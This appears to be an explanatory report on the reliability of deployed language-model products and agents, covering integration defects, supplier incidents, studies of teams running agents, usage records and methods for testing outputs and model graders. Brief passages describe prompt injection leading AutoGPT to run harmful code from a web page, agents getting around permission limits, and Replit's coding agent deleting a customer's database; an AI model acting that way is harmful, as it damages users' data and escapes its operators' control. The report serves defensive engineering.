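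It is unclear how much all this matters. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to allow for the missing tasks and developers, and estimates a speedup of 20% under assumptions chosen to favour a high figure. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Some of the difference may arise because these were different people, many with newer tools, but the earlier 40-point error is a reason to doubt that all of it is real.

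METR expects selection to become a bigger problem as the tools improve. It is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials that assign each developer to work either always or never with AI. The second design would give developers less reason to withhold particular tasks, but might deter even more of those who depend on AI from taking part. Selection was less of a problem in Penda's trial because research assistants enrolled the patients, so clinicians couldn't save the difficult ones for a day when the tool was available.

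## Studies of the code that connects models to other software

At Penda Health, the software didn't always display AI Consult's red alerts, so clinicians could miss correct warnings from the model. This is an integration defect, a fault that developers can fix by changing how the parts of a system interact, without changing the model. Researchers find such defects by reading code, bug reports and suppliers' incident records.

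In *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?*, Shao, Huang and colleagues (2024) count a failure as an integration defect if each component works as specified on its own, the combination fails, and changing how the components interact would alleviate the failure. Retraining the model or patching somebody else's library doesn't count as such a change. The test is generous because the change only has to alleviate the failure, not eliminate it. If a chatbot invents answers, and clearer instructions would make it do so less often, that is an integration defect even though a better model might have helped just as much. The test therefore identifies what a product team could improve, but not how much of a failure is due to the model.

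### A hundred applications from 2024

In May 2024 researchers collected the code of 100 open-source applications that combine a language model with retrieval. Most of the applications answered questions about documents, planned tasks or chatted with users, and 82 used a GPT model. The researchers read more than 3,000 issue reports and confirmed 320 user-reported defects, then searched every application for similar ones, which brought the total to 546. They sorted the defects into 18 patterns with four causes, and 77 applications had more than three of the patterns.

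| Cause | Patterns, with the applications affected |
|---|---|
| Poor prompts or queries | Unclear context in the prompt (77%), imprecise retrieval (45%) |
| Misread interfaces | Input too long for the model (85%), unchecked input formats (83%), unnecessary output (36%), incompatible output formats (26%), badly divided documents (22%), poor text embedding (15%), conflicting database entries (8%), connections lost when idle (11 of 13) |
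| Ignored software context | Poor handling of conversation history (44%), missing restrictions in the prompt (14%), weak error handling (10%), no final output (21 of 24) |
| Neglected system resources | Poor memory management (23%), competition for resources (12 of 13), mismatched speeds (10 of 13), access to other users' data (10 of 19) |

The table gives counts for patterns that could arise in only a few of the applications. All the figures show how many applications contained a defect, not how often it caused trouble, so a fault that appears only with scanned documents counts as much as one that spoils every conversation. The applications were also public projects, and companies may test their private code more thoroughly.

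When the task planner babyAGI was given the task "prepare a farewell", it searched its database for that phrase, which was too vague to match any relevant notes. The program could already break the task into steps such as inviting guests and ordering food, so the fix was to search for each step separately.

The finance module of the document tool h2oGPT needed answers in JSON, a strict text format with named fields. GPT-3 sometimes wrote them in a different notation, which the program failed to decode. Even when the JSON was valid, a field could be missing or a price could lack its dollar sign.

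DB-GPT, which turns plain-language requests into database queries, did not account for the software it was connected to. When researchers gave it 1,534 requests, 24% of its queries contained syntax errors. The database returned an error code, but DB-GPT only showed the user a message that an application error had occurred. Simple rules, or a second attempt with the error message included, would have repaired 26.9% of the faulty queries, cutting the error rate to about 17.5%.

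langchain-chatbot had a timing bug, a type of system resource problem. Its developers assumed the model would always work faster than the code that used its output, so the bug appeared only when the model was slower. In a test, GPT-4 took 0.82 seconds per file and the other code took 0.66, and the program crashed when it tried to fetch a result that didn't exist yet.

### What newer features have fixed

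The most common defect of 2024, input that was too long, is now much easier to avoid. One application, Quivr, sent the model the entire conversation each time and hit a limit of 4,096 tokens after three or four exchanges. Another failed on the text of *Le Petit Prince*. Many current models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, so both inputs would fit easily. But long inputs still cost more, and the software must select which parts of a long history to keep.

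Suppliers also now let developers enforce an output format. The developer supplies a schema, which describes the required fields and their types, and the service restricts the model to text that fits the schema. This would have prevented h2oGPT's decoding failures and missing fields, but it can't guarantee that the price in the field is correct.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, spares developers from writing a different connection for every combination of the two, but it has brought its own faults. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) found that the most common were in setting up and configuring servers, tools and host applications. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) sorted 833 fault reports from 473 code repositories into 73 types, many of which occur when programs exchange messages,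 keep a session open or cancel a request. Neither paper can show whether MCP has reduced faults overall, because fault reports don't record how many connections work.

The defects that remain are hard to repair, even with a recent model. In *LIDL*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) assembled 146 of them, mostly from Shao and colleagues' library. In one, an assistant searched the web when a user asked it, "What can you do?" Nobody had written a prompt describing the assistant's abilities, though the code that chose between sub-agents looked responsible. In another, a program wouldn't start because a configuration file failed to list a package it needed.

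LIDL, the system the paper presents, maps how a project's code, prompts and configuration files relate to each other. It then has a model judge whether correcting each suspect file would remove the symptom. Using GPT-5.6 Terra, LIDL put a correct file among its first three guesses for 112 of the 146 defects, or 77%, and a correct line for half. But when the same model used those results to try to repair the defects, only 17 of its 146 patches passed the tests, so finding the right file is evidently not the main obstacle. The repair attempts used one fixed prompt and budget, and a coding agent with more freedom might do better. However, the defects came from public projects, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

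### Four places where a refund assistant can fail

A mistake at any step of retrieval can give the model the wrong document. The software first cuts the shop's documents into passages and turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a customer asks a question, the software embeds it the same way and fetches the passages with the closest embeddings. FastGPT, one of the applications from 2024, cut documents after a set number of characters, even in the middle of a table. Cutting a shop's returns policy this way could separate "sale items" from "14 days". Another application, ChatDocs, answered a query about climate change with cooking recipes because both mentioned temperature.

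Shao and colleagues recommend checking how relevant each passage is before giving it to the model. That would remove the recipes, but it wouldn't help with last year's returns policy, which is just as relevant to the question as this year's. An embedding reflects what a passage is about, not whether it is still in force. The shop has to delete the old policy from the index, or date each version and have the software filter by date.

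Tool calls can be wrong in form or in content. *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026), which classified 1,268 agent bugs, makes this distinction for calls that developers write, but it applies equally to calls that models write. For example, a model might have to refund a customer £40 for a pair of boots. If it writes "forty pounds" where the payment system requires a number, a schema check will reject the call. If it writes 80 instead of 40, the call has the right form, and the scaffold can catch the mistake only by comparing the amount with the order. If it refunds the wrong pair of boots and both pairs cost £40, the call will pass both checks.

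The tool's reply can also cause trouble. In a 2024 case that Tan and colleagues describe, the software sent a field for tool results even when there were none, and the supplier's interface rejected the whole message. The error pointed to the call to the model, but the mistake was in the code that prepared the message.

Agents often have wider permissions than their task needs. An agent typically logs in to other systems with its own account, which can see every customer's data, and then acts for whoever is talking to it. Shao and colleagues call this acting as a "super-user". Of the 19 applications that could run system commands, 10 failed to keep users' data apart. AutoGPT, for example, let its agent read and change any file in a shared workspace without checking whose it was. In the shop, the order system should receive the customer's identity with each request and return only that customer's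 orders, whatever query the model sends. Narrow permissions also limit accidents, such as when Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's database.

Prompt injection, in which the model treats untrusted text as instructions, is the hardest of the four problems to eliminate. The model receives the shop's instructions, the customer's message and any retrieved documents as one stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish the parts it should follow from the rest. Shao and colleagues showed that a request to summarise a web page could lead AutoGPT to run harmful code from that page. Clearer instructions and filters reduce the risk, but developers can't count on them to stop every attempt, so it is safer to limit what the agent can do when one succeeds. For example, the payment system can block any refund larger than the amount the customer paid, even if a message has persuaded the model to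 issue it.

### When the fault is on the supplier's side

A product can also get worse when the company that built it has changed nothing. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three faults in Anthropic's systems that degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. A wrong setting on some servers corrupted the output. A fault in a compiler, which translates the model's program for a particular chip, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, so it has to check every change on all of them.

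Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the first of these faults from 5 August to 4 September. In it, the company thanks users whose detailed reports helped to find the bugs. For Anthropic, these were integration defects that it could fix without retraining any model, but customers using Claude couldn't have fixed them. Staying on one version of the model, as some teams do because upgrades break their systems, wouldn't have protected those customers, since the version never changed.

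The faults of spring 2026 were in the Claude Code product and did not affect customers who called the model directly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two causes besides the instruction to be less wordy. On 4 March, the company reduced the default amount of reasoning because long waits made the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April after users complained. The second cause was a change meant to save money by clearing the model's earlier reasoning once when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Shao and colleagues had found poor handling of history in 44% of the small open-source projects they studied, and this bug was a similar fault in a leading supplier's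 product. An executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", according to Fortune (2026).

In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) analysed all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft service that runs AI models. About 60% arose in the inference engine, the software that runs the model, mostly because requests timed out or the hardware ran out of capacity. Nearly all the incidents affected only one endpoint, the address where customers send requests for a particular model.

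On some long requests, the customer's side received a timeout error even though the server went on to finish the answer. The same uncertainty about whether a request was completed can lead the refund assistant to pay twice. Microsoft's remedies included sending answers piece by piece, which keeps the connection open. For one customer, timeouts fell from 2.72% of requests to 0.47% between February and March 2025.

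### Why monitoring can miss a drop in quality

Ordinary monitoring checks whether a service responds, how quickly, and how often it returns an error, so it can miss a bad answer that arrives on time and without an error. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. In 14.5% of the high-severity incidents it studied, the service returned a result normally but the content was poor, or a content filter had malfunctioned.

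People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in the generative AI services and 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. The AI figure is higher partly because nearly half of those services were still in development or preview. More sensitive monitors would raise more false alarms, which already made up 11.0% of the incidents monitors reported in AI services, compared with 3.8% in the other services.

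In Ranganathan and colleagues' newer data, monitors detected 74% of incidents, and only about 5 of the 156 involved invalid output from a wrong setting. Bad output may be rarer than Chen and colleagues' figures suggest, but the records include only incidents that somebody noticed. Ranganathan and colleagues recommend closer monitoring of little-used endpoints to catch "silent degradations".

A supplier can also run a benchmark regularly and watch the score, but small drops are hard to detect. Suppose a routing fault affects 16% of requests and lowers their success rate from 80% to 60%. The overall rate falls by only 3.2 percentage points. To detect that fall four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a supplier would need about 2,600 tasks before the change and 2,600 after. Running the same tasks both times reduces the number, but the supplier would still need many.

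Affected users see a drop of 20 points, and in Anthropic's case they tended to be the same people each time. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains that the routing was "sticky", so a conversation that reached the wrong server usually stayed there. Some customers could therefore complain bitterly while others noticed nothing. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read to investigate.

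The instruction to be less wordy caused a similar difficulty in 2026. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when it ran a broader set, removing one line of the instructions at a time.

### Are these just ordinary bugs?

Most of these problems are arguably familiar from other software. Chen and colleagues attribute the incidents they studied to infrastructure problems (27.2%), configuration (24.5%), code bugs (21.5%), customers' incorrect use (14.1%) and operators' mistakes (12.7%), categories that would apply to almost any cloud service. After Anthropic's 2025 postmortem, a commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed to an apparent lack of unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers routinely write for each piece of code. Tan and colleagues accept that three of their four example defects resemble traditional ones and that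 tools could find these before the program runs. One of the defects Shao and colleagues describe is a program that doesn't free memory before loading something else, which makes it hard to accept their claim that the causes and remedies they found are all unique to language models.

Some evidence points the other way. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* reports that protocol-related faults differ clearly from the other faults in the same programs. Islam and colleagues cite an earlier test in which the best automatic repair tool fixed 32% of traditional software issues but only 3.33% of issues in agent systems. The two sets may have differed in difficulty, so the gap is only suggestive. At Microsoft, incidents in generative AI services took about 70% longer to mitigate than other incidents. Chen and colleagues say this is partly because they are hard to diagnose, since strange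 output can come from a faulty chip, a wrong setting, a code defect or a customer's misuse.

The sceptic is mostly right about causes, and a company can prevent many of these faults with methods that programmers have used for decades. But the argument is wrong about detection, because a missing package stops a program from starting, while a missing prompt lets it run and produce a fluent answer to the wrong question.

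Anthropic's history bug was a plain coding mistake that got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole system and use by the company's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and an unrelated change hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have noticed it. Finding the cause took more than a week. Afterwards, Anthropic had two of its models review the faulty change and the related code, and Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't.

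## Interviews and surveys of teams that run deployed agents

Interviews and surveys can explain why a team gave its agent so few permissions or still runs last year's model, which researchers can rarely tell from the product's code. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams whose agents had real users, 14 of them in production and 6 in final pilots. They also ran an online survey, which drew 306 valid responses from people who build agents. The research took place between April and November 2025. They concluded that teams give up some of what a model could do in exchange for control, and get reliability from the design of the system around the model.

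The main analysis uses only 86 of the 306 survey responses, those about agents in production or pilots. Every question was optional, so a headline percentage may be based on even fewer answers, and some findings come from the interviews alone.

| Finding | Share | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Runs at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| Mainly serves people, not other software | 92.5% | 67 survey answers |
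| Can take minutes or longer to respond | 66% | 53 survey answers |
| Has people check the agent's output | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| Uses an off-the-shelf model without retraining | 70% | 20 interviewed teams |
| Has no formal benchmark | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |

Even if the samples were random, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points for the 68% figure, which is based on 60 answers, and about 15 points for the 74% figure, which is based on 31.

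### Short runs and narrow permissions

In the survey, 47% of deployed agents run fewer than five steps before a person intervenes. The interviewed teams said they set such limits because problems were complex, the agent's plans varied from run to run, and long runs were slow. A limit leaves fewer steps over which errors can add up and lets a person catch a mistake before the agent builds on it, though it doesn't make any individual step more accurate.

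Sixteen of the 20 teams also set the order of the agent's steps in advance. One agent that handles insurance claims always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks, though it decides how to do each step. Only one team lets its agent explore freely. That agent moves code to a new version of Spark, a data-processing system. It works in a sandbox, an isolated copy where it can't damage anything, and its changes leave the sandbox only after passing automatic checks.

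Restricted permissions are another common form of control. Six teams let their agents read data but not change it. For example, one agent investigates outages, writes a bug report and proposes a plan, which engineers carry out. Another team gives its agent the same access rights as the person using it, but says enforcing this remains difficult because the agent can get around the restrictions when tools and documents have conflicting permissions.

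Teams often release an agent to their own staff first, since mistakes do less harm there and someone who knows the work can correct them. Employees are the main users of 52% of the surveyed agents. Agents for outside customers also tend to assist an expert who makes the final decision, such as a nurse checking an insurance authorisation.

All this checking takes time, but most teams can accept the delay. The interviewed teams said that an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times faster than a colleague who has other work to do. Fifteen of the 20 agents can work in the background, and some process requests in overnight batches. Voice agents are the exception, because a caller notices even a short delay.

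### Why upgrades can break a working agent

Fourteen of the 20 teams use models as the supplier provides them. Retraining takes a lot of work, and a team may have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changes. Two teams found that the models were already good enough. Most survey respondents also write their agents' instructions by hand, sometimes with a model's help, and only 9% use software that optimises them automatically. The interviewed teams said they prefer methods they can understand and change quickly.

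Teams that avoid retraining can still have trouble upgrading to a new model. One team with a software development agent keeps old models running alongside new ones because the new ones can break its workflows. A team adjusts its scaffold, instructions and tests to the way one model behaves, so a model that scores higher on benchmarks can still make the product worse. Long instructions probably add to the problem. About one deployed agent in eight has instructions of more than 10,000 tokens, and the interviews suggest that instructions grow as teams add rules and exceptions. Since suppliers retire old models, a team can usually only postpone adapting to a new one.

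### How teams judge the output

Teams use human evaluation for 74% of deployed agents, a model grader for 52%, fixed rules for 42%, and both a model grader and human review for 39%. The paper's abstract describes the 74% as agents that "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents could choose several methods, so the figure includes any agent for which human evaluation is used at all. In two of the interviewed cases, a grader scores its confidence in each response and sends the low-scoring ones to experts. The experts also review a random sample of the high-scoring ones, which is sensible because a grader can be wrong even when its confidence score is high.

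Fifteen of the 20 teams have no formal benchmark. They compare versions on live users, monitor the agent in production and collect feedback. Several had practical reasons for this:

- Regulated fields have little public data. The insurance team spent months collecting and labelling its own.
- A company that automates customer communication adapts its agent to each client's tools and local way of speaking, so no single test would suit all its clients.
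- Feedback can be slow. A mistake by the insurance agent may come to light only as a financial loss or a delayed approval for a patient, whereas a coding agent can run the code and see whether it works.

Only 39% of respondents had compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the work, and 26% said no meaningful comparison existed. Yet 80% gave higher productivity as a reason for building the agent. Many of these teams evidently believe their agent saves time but have not tested it against the alternative.

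### Does control make agents reliable?

Pan and colleagues explain what teams do and why, but they don't report how often the agents fail, so their study can't show that tightly controlled agents are more reliable than others. Some of the controls have an obvious benefit, such as denying an agent write access to a database so that it can't delete the data. The researchers also chose to study teams that had deployed an agent. If abandoned projects used the same short runs and fixed workflows, those choices wouldn't explain why the deployed projects succeeded.

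The full survey includes prototypes and research systems, which tend to run more steps before a person intervenes. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that teams tighten control as they approach release. It could also mean that agents designed for long runs never reach release. The survey recorded each system only once, so its data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The claim that reliability is the biggest challenge also has limited support. It is based on the 11 of 29 respondents who ranked "core technical performance" first, and that category includes speed, growth in users and computing resources as well as reliability.

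Many participants came from the researchers' professional networks, from events and an online course at Berkeley, and from social media. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. The results clearly depend on who was asked, since 17 of the 20 interviewed teams had written their own scaffold, while 61% of survey respondents with deployed agents used a ready-made framework. The answers are self-reported, and a person who approves everything without reading it still counts as human oversight. Pan and colleagues warn against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

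Another possible explanation for the short runs is that models aren't capable enough to work alone for longer. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) interpret the ten-step limit this way. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, they gave models 150 customer-support tasks in a simulated computer-parts shop, and the best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of them. In one task, GPT-5 had to find support tickets that belonged under "returns", and it missed one from a customer who wanted a refund and mentioned that the package had arrived.

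The two explanations overlap, because a team has more reason to restrict a model that makes mistakes. If teams set the limits because models are weak, they should relax those limits as models improve. Pan and colleagues, however, think human involvement may last as a deliberate part of the design.

### What usage records add

Usage records can partly test the survey answers, since they capture what people did rather than what they said they did. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) is the closest in time. It examined 7,581 code changes that GitHub's Copilot agent proposed in public projects between August and November 2025, the last months of Pan and colleagues' study. The agent typically went through 35 rounds of reasoning and action, over about 15 minutes, before anyone could comment on its work. That number of rounds is well above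 the step limit most survey respondents reported, though a round isn't quite the same as a step in the survey.

Nobody sent the agent feedback on 58% of the proposed changes, but people often still supervised its work. Projects rejected 38% of these changes, and developers added work of their own to 38% of the ones that were merged. Projects merged only about 22% of all proposed changes without feedback to the agent or extra work by a developer.

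This suggests that a ten-step limit is only one way to bound an agent's autonomy. Copilot's agent can run for a long time because its permissions are limited and its change has no effect on the project until somebody merges it. However, it may do a lot of work in the wrong direction before then. In one project, it repeated the same naming mistake in three successive attempts at a task, even though the developer had rewritten the task's title to prevent it.

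Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records from Claude Code to see how long the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median stretch was about 45 seconds and had barely changed for months, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly. The growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that better models were only part of the reason and that users were also learning to trust the agent with more. How long the agent works on its own may therefore reflect a design choice more than a hard limit on capability.

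New users let the agent act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in, although they may also have been giving the agent harder tasks.

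Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls by customers' own agents. About 73% appeared to involve a person, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, where approving each step is least practical. Claude made these estimates and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, but customers may also review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

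Later records show a similar pattern in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. The analysis excludes sessions that run without a user present, so it misses much of the least supervised work.

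OpenAI's records show faster change. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that in December 2025, 2.1% of individual Codex users gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did, though a model estimated those hours from a small sample of users. About two-thirds of users in organisations, however, never ran two agents at once during a week in June.

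Inside OpenAI, 29% of Codex users ran five or more agents at once at some point during one week. The heaviest 1% of users ran several agents in parallel and accumulated about 71 hours or more of agent work in a day, so they can't have been approving every step. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research teams were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

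OpenAI's staff are an unusual group because they have unlimited use of Codex and a lot of shared expertise. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* also points out that every number comes from OpenAI, which sells Codex. Outsiders have little to check such numbers against, because earlier public datasets lack the agents' logs, remove the prompts and output, or lean towards successful sessions, as *AgentLogs* (2026) explains. More importantly, hours of agent work don't measure how closely anyone supervises it. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models, so how much supervision they need still varies a lot with the work.

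The ten-step figure is therefore a poor guide to coding agents in 2026, and Copilot's records suggest this was already true of some coding agents in 2025. The broader finding about control is less outdated, because most people still use agents in short stretches. Where runs have become longer, restricted permissions and a final review can partly replace step limits.

Much less is known about the insurance, personnel and customer-care agents in Pan and colleagues' interviews than about coding agents. Software development accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's data, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Programmers can give an agent more freedom partly because they can test its work and reject it before it takes effect. Long unsupervised runs by coding agents could justify giving the shoe shop's assistant the same freedom only if the shop had a similar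 safeguard, such as holding each refund until a clerk approves it.

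## How a team tests its own product before and after release

Three-quarters of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no formal benchmark. A public benchmark would be little help to the shoe shop, because none includes the shop's returns policy, its payment system or the way its customers write. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes an attempt to fill this gap by matching 17 organisations using generative AI products with 16 specialist testing firms. One lesson was that the tolerance for error depends on the use, and is lower in a clinic than in customer service. The shop therefore has to decide for itself what to test and which results are good enough.

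### Collecting cases and sorting the failures

The shop's own inbox is the best place to start collecting test cases. Past enquiries contain real misspellings, missing order numbers and two questions in one message, and the records show what staff did about them. Staff make mistakes, so somebody should check their decisions against the policy before using them as correct answers. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from a Singapore government agency, suggests at least 30 to 50 test prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. If real cases are scarce, a model can write variations on them, but simulated customers are a poor guide to how real customers behave.

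The team can estimate how often the assistant will fail in ordinary use by testing it on a random sample of past enquiries, but the sample will contain few of the rare cases that do the most damage, such as a customer asking for a refund on somebody else's order. The team has to add those cases deliberately and should report their results separately, because a pass rate on a set with many difficult cases is a poor estimate of performance in ordinary use.

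Suppose the assistant fails 15 of the first 60 cases. The team reads the logs and finds that the search fetched last year's policy in six cases, the model got the amount wrong in four, the reply left out the need to post the boots back in three, and the hand-over went to an unread queue in two. If the team had looked only at the 75% pass rate, it might have tried to find a better model, which would have left at least the eight search and hand-over failures unfixed.

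Some of the successes are worth reading too. IMDA warns that a correct answer can hide a fault, for example when the search fetches irrelevant documents and the model answers correctly anyway. In the shop, a model working from last year's policy might answer correctly about boots but wrongly about sale items.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine national governments and the EU, recommends much the same routine to outside evaluators of models in *Best Practice* (2026). The paper recommends starting with small runs to find bugs in the test itself, keeping full logs with the model version and settings, and sorting failures systematically.

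### Criteria that change as people read

A criterion like "handles the refund correctly" is too vague to grade. IMDA suggests splitting long answers into separate claims. In its example, a reply about wireless headphones contains five: the customer can get a refund, must return the headphones within 14 days, pays the postage, will get a full refund, and will get it within 5 to 7 business days after the returned headphones arrive. Precision is the share of the reply's claims that are correct, and completeness is the share of the required claims that it includes. A reply that leaves out the postage but gets the other four claims right has 100% precision and 80% completeness.

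The criteria should also fail an assistant that does nothing. Caban cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks, presumably because the right outcome was often to leave the booking unchanged. The shop's test has the same weakness when the correct decision is to refuse a refund, so a pass should also require a proper explanation to the customer.

Teams rarely get their criteria for judging a model's outputs right at the first attempt. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports on nine practitioners who built tests for a model that extracted names from tweets. The researchers' tool, EvalGen, suggested criteria and wrote several possible checks for each. The participants marked outputs as good or bad, and the tool kept the checks that best matched their marks. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but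 they often worked out their criteria only by grading, a problem the researchers named criteria drift.

When participants saw a new kind of bad output, some wanted to add a criterion and others reinterpreted an existing one. For example, two participants at first rejected any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most entities to be proper nouns. People also meant different things by the same rule. One participant took "no hashtags" to mean leaving out #Nike altogether, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which tested only for the symbol and so suited only the second participant.

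Nine people using one tool are too few to establish how common criteria drift is. But Shankar and colleagues give a good reason to think that more time would not eliminate it. The criteria depended on the outputs people had seen, and a new model or prompt produces new outputs. It is also hard to tell a sensible correction from a lower standard, and accepting "most" instead of "all" might be either. At the shop, whoever is responsible for the refund policy should make that decision, not the developer who wants to release the assistant.

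Criteria drift conflicts with IMDA's advice to set the pass mark before testing, which is meant to stop teams from changing the standard to fit their results. The International Network offers a workable compromise. It divides the cases into a handful for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning, and 20% to 30% that nobody looks at until the final run. The team can change its prompts and criteria as often as it likes on the tuning cases, then freeze both before the final run. The drawback is that the final test is small, with only 40 to 60 cases out of 200. Once the team has read the failures in the final set and fixed them, it needs fresh cases for the next release.

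### Checking the grader

Ordinary code should grade whatever it can, such as whether the payment request matches the order and whether the assistant sent it only once. Participants in a study by Shankar and colleagues preferred code for checking formats, counts and required phrases, partly because they could see what it did by reading it. Experts, in this case experienced refund clerks, can judge whether an explanation is clear and fair, but they are slow, which is the usual reason for adding a model grader.

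Before relying on a model grader, the team should compare it with the experts, and simple agreement is a bad measure for this. Suppose two clerks grade 100 replies, settle their differences, and pass 90. A grader that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time and catches no bad replies. A second grader fails 4 of the 10 bad replies and 4 of the 90 good ones, so it also agrees 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa distinguishes the two by correcting for chance:

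κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often the grader and the clerks agree, and p_e is how often they would agree by chance, given how many replies each side passes. Kappa is 0 for the first grader and 0.39 for the second.

The second grader is still somewhat useful if the team corrects for its errors. It fails 40% of bad replies and 4.4% of good ones. If it fails 8% of a new batch, the true share of bad replies is about (8 − 4.4) / (40 − 4.4), or 10%. If it fails 12% of the next batch, the true share is about 21%, so a small rise in the grader's figure can mean failures have doubled. These estimates are very rough because the 40% comes from only ten bad replies. Finding more bad replies for the clerks to grade, on top of the random sample, would help.

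Caban proposes minimum values for Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure of chance-corrected agreement: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scoring and 0.80 for release decisions. The last two are Caban's own suggestions. Of the 55 papers on evaluating agents that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no chance-corrected figure. Caban chose the papers to cover particular kinds of failure, so this isn't an estimate for the whole field.

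Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model graders on about 541,000 judgements, each comparing two answers. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons with expert verdicts, the graders agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, but kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was only 0.38 to 0.51. The correction for chance can't explain the whole gap. If "first", "second" and "tie" were equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Much of the gap probably comes from comparisons that people called a tie, which the agreement figure leaves out and kappa apparently includes.

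The results also depended heavily on the test. On JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. A shop therefore has to test a grader on the shop's own replies rather than choose one from a general ranking.

Two of the graders gave nearly the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, but they favoured answers in one position. Qwen 3 8B preferred the answer in its favoured position about 69% of the time, even though each answer appeared in both positions. The preference for longer answers that earlier studies had reported was almost absent in all 21 graders. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) points out that grading each reply separately avoids the position problem. It also cites evidence that graders favour text they wrote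 themselves, which is a reason to try a grader from a different supplier.

Agreement among several graders does not show that their scores are accurate. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model graders scored the comprehensiveness of legal reasoning. Their agreement with each other was 0.41, but each correlated only weakly (0.16 to 0.33) with the average of three human scores. However, the humans' agreement with each other was only 0.09, so their average was itself an unreliable standard.

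Graders can do much better with a precise task. In *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark on responding to cyberattacks, a security expert and three model graders used the same rubric and reached an agreement of 0.94 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. No model grader noticeably favoured its own family of models. The two studies differ in subject as well as rubric, so the comparison proves little by itself. But if the shop's clerks can't agree on what a "friendly" reply is, a model grader has no correct answer to match.

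### What 100 cases can show

If the assistant passes 90 of 100 independent cases, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about twice that on either side, so the true pass rate is plausibly between 84% and 96%, and a second version that passes 93 may be no better.

A trial of 20 conversations can reveal an obvious fault, but it can't show that serious faults are rare. If 18 go well, a 95% confidence interval for the assistant's success rate runs from about 70% to 97%. Even an assistant that fails one conversation in ten would get through all 20 without a failure 12% of the time.

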